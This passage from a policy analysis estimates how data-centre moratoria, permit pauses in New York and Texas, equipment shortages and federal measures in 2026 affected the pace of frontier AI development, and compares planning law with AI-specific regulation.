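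| Texas permit pause, September 2026 | Air and stormwater permits | 56 days | Permits already issued |

New York's order was the first statewide moratorium on data centres. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) estimates that it halted $10 billion of development. The order probably matters little to frontier developers, because the largest data centres weren't going to New York, according to Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026).

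Texas matters much more because it is the country's fastest-growing data-centre market. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid, covering water use, financing, ownership and effects on neighbours. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving large connections the same day. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the regulator cleared some anyway, then suspended them and shut down its electronic filing system after campaigners noticed.

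Permits resumed on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT has also sorted the queue and will leave 373 projects, with requests totalling 302 gigawatts, out of its first group study. The pause may continue under the next governor, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws.

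Frontier developers mostly avoided the Texas freeze. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene already had its permits and power. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by 10 September, and that Epoch AI estimates the last two came online around 1 November. The first permit after the freeze apparently went to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for a $24 billion data centre. The permit pause delayed that project by at most 56 days, and by less if the regulator would have spent some of that time on its review. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a permit delayed in autumn 2026 could hardly affect a model before late 2027.

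### Rules and shortages

Many data centres are late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the US capacity due that year would arrive late or not at all. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, attributes the delays mainly to shortages of power and of electrical equipment such as transformers. Companies had promised at least 16 gigawatts for 2026 but were building only about 5. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to be ready on time, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*.

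The causes are hard to separate, because a six-month permit adds no delay to a project already waiting a year for a transformer. Grid capacity also depends partly on rules. A utility's lack of spare power is a physical shortage, but officials decide who waits, who pays for new lines and whether a company may build its own plant. A 2025 Texas law, for instance, makes large users pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. The Texas grid pause is easier to classify, because it resulted from an order by the governor.

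By a rough estimate, all these delays together could make AI capabilities arrive 6 to 20 days late. Goldman Sachs puts US data-centre demand at 31 gigawatts in 2025. If another 16 gigawatts were due in 2026 and 30% to 50% of that was late, the country would have 10% to 17% less capacity than planned. That is four to seven weeks of growth if compute grows fourfold a year, and 6 to 20 days of progress if compute accounts for 20% to 40% of progress. The true figure could be higher, because most of the shortfall is at AI sites while the total includes ordinary cloud computing. It could also be lower, because the leading developers can outbid everyone else for the capacity that gets built.

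Zoning and permits account for only part of those 6 to 20 days, probably a small part, because Sightline mainly blamed equipment and power. On the same assumptions, local rules would have to deprive the leading developers of at least a quarter of their compute to delay the frontier by 30 days. No loss close to that size had happened by December 2026. The data centres cancelled in 2026 would have opened in 2027 and 2028, so the cancellations will have more effect in those years.

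### Where blocked projects go

A blocked project slows AI less if its developer builds somewhere else. Public counts don't track developers from a cancelled site to their next one, so the evidence is indirect. Total construction has kept growing. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), a summary of the property firm's figures, reports record building in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia. That is consistent with developers moving away from Virginia's crowded grid and angry residents, though Atlanta may simply have had more power available.

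Moving still takes time. Only 1.4% of the space in the main US markets was vacant, so a developer that loses a site can't easily rent a substitute. Some developers bypass the grid instead of moving to another state, as Chevron and Microsoft are doing in Texas with a power plant that needs no grid connection. Going abroad offers limited relief. According to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*, Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites, and a new Danish law could put data centres last in the queue for electricity.

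### Federal help and its limits

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to offer federal land for them. That September, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let companies that did not yet have an air permit start building the parts of a site that emit nothing. In October, the energy secretary asked federal regulators for rules that would let large electricity users connect to the grid faster.

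These measures don't affect the step at which Amazon failed. States and local governments control zoning, and most data centres stand on private land, where a federal environmental review is often unnecessary. The day after Amazon's agreement with Loudoun County, Trump urged developers to win over communities by paying them a "dividend". He had more reason to suggest this because Washington can't order a county to approve a data centre.

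Some proposals in Congress would also burden developers. In July 2026 a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, which would slow frontier development far more than any county's zoning because developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.

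### Older laws and AI laws

General law has cost frontier developers much more than American AI law has. Anthropic's copyright settlement equals 1,500 maximum fines under California's SB 53. Planning law also requires permission in advance, so a county board can refuse a data centre before construction starts, whereas no US regulator has a routine power to refuse a training run.

It is less certain whether general law has slowed frontier development more than AI-specific law has. Copyright suits have not visibly delayed it, and local rules can explain at most a few days of delay so far. Planning rules are more likely to matter than copyright, because their effects grow with each cancelled site and developers can't settle with 300 towns at once. But these rules depend on enforcement, and a company can build faster than a regulator responds, as xAI did with its turbines.

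They are also poorly targeted if the goal is to make AI safer. A county that caps data centres at 25 megawatts is protecting its grid and its residents' bills, and the cap applies equally to a data centre that stores hospital records and one that trains frontier models. Voters may care less about this distinction. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes an exit poll in which most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Many of them can vote on where Anthropic or OpenAI puts its chips, even though they have no vote on what it trains.
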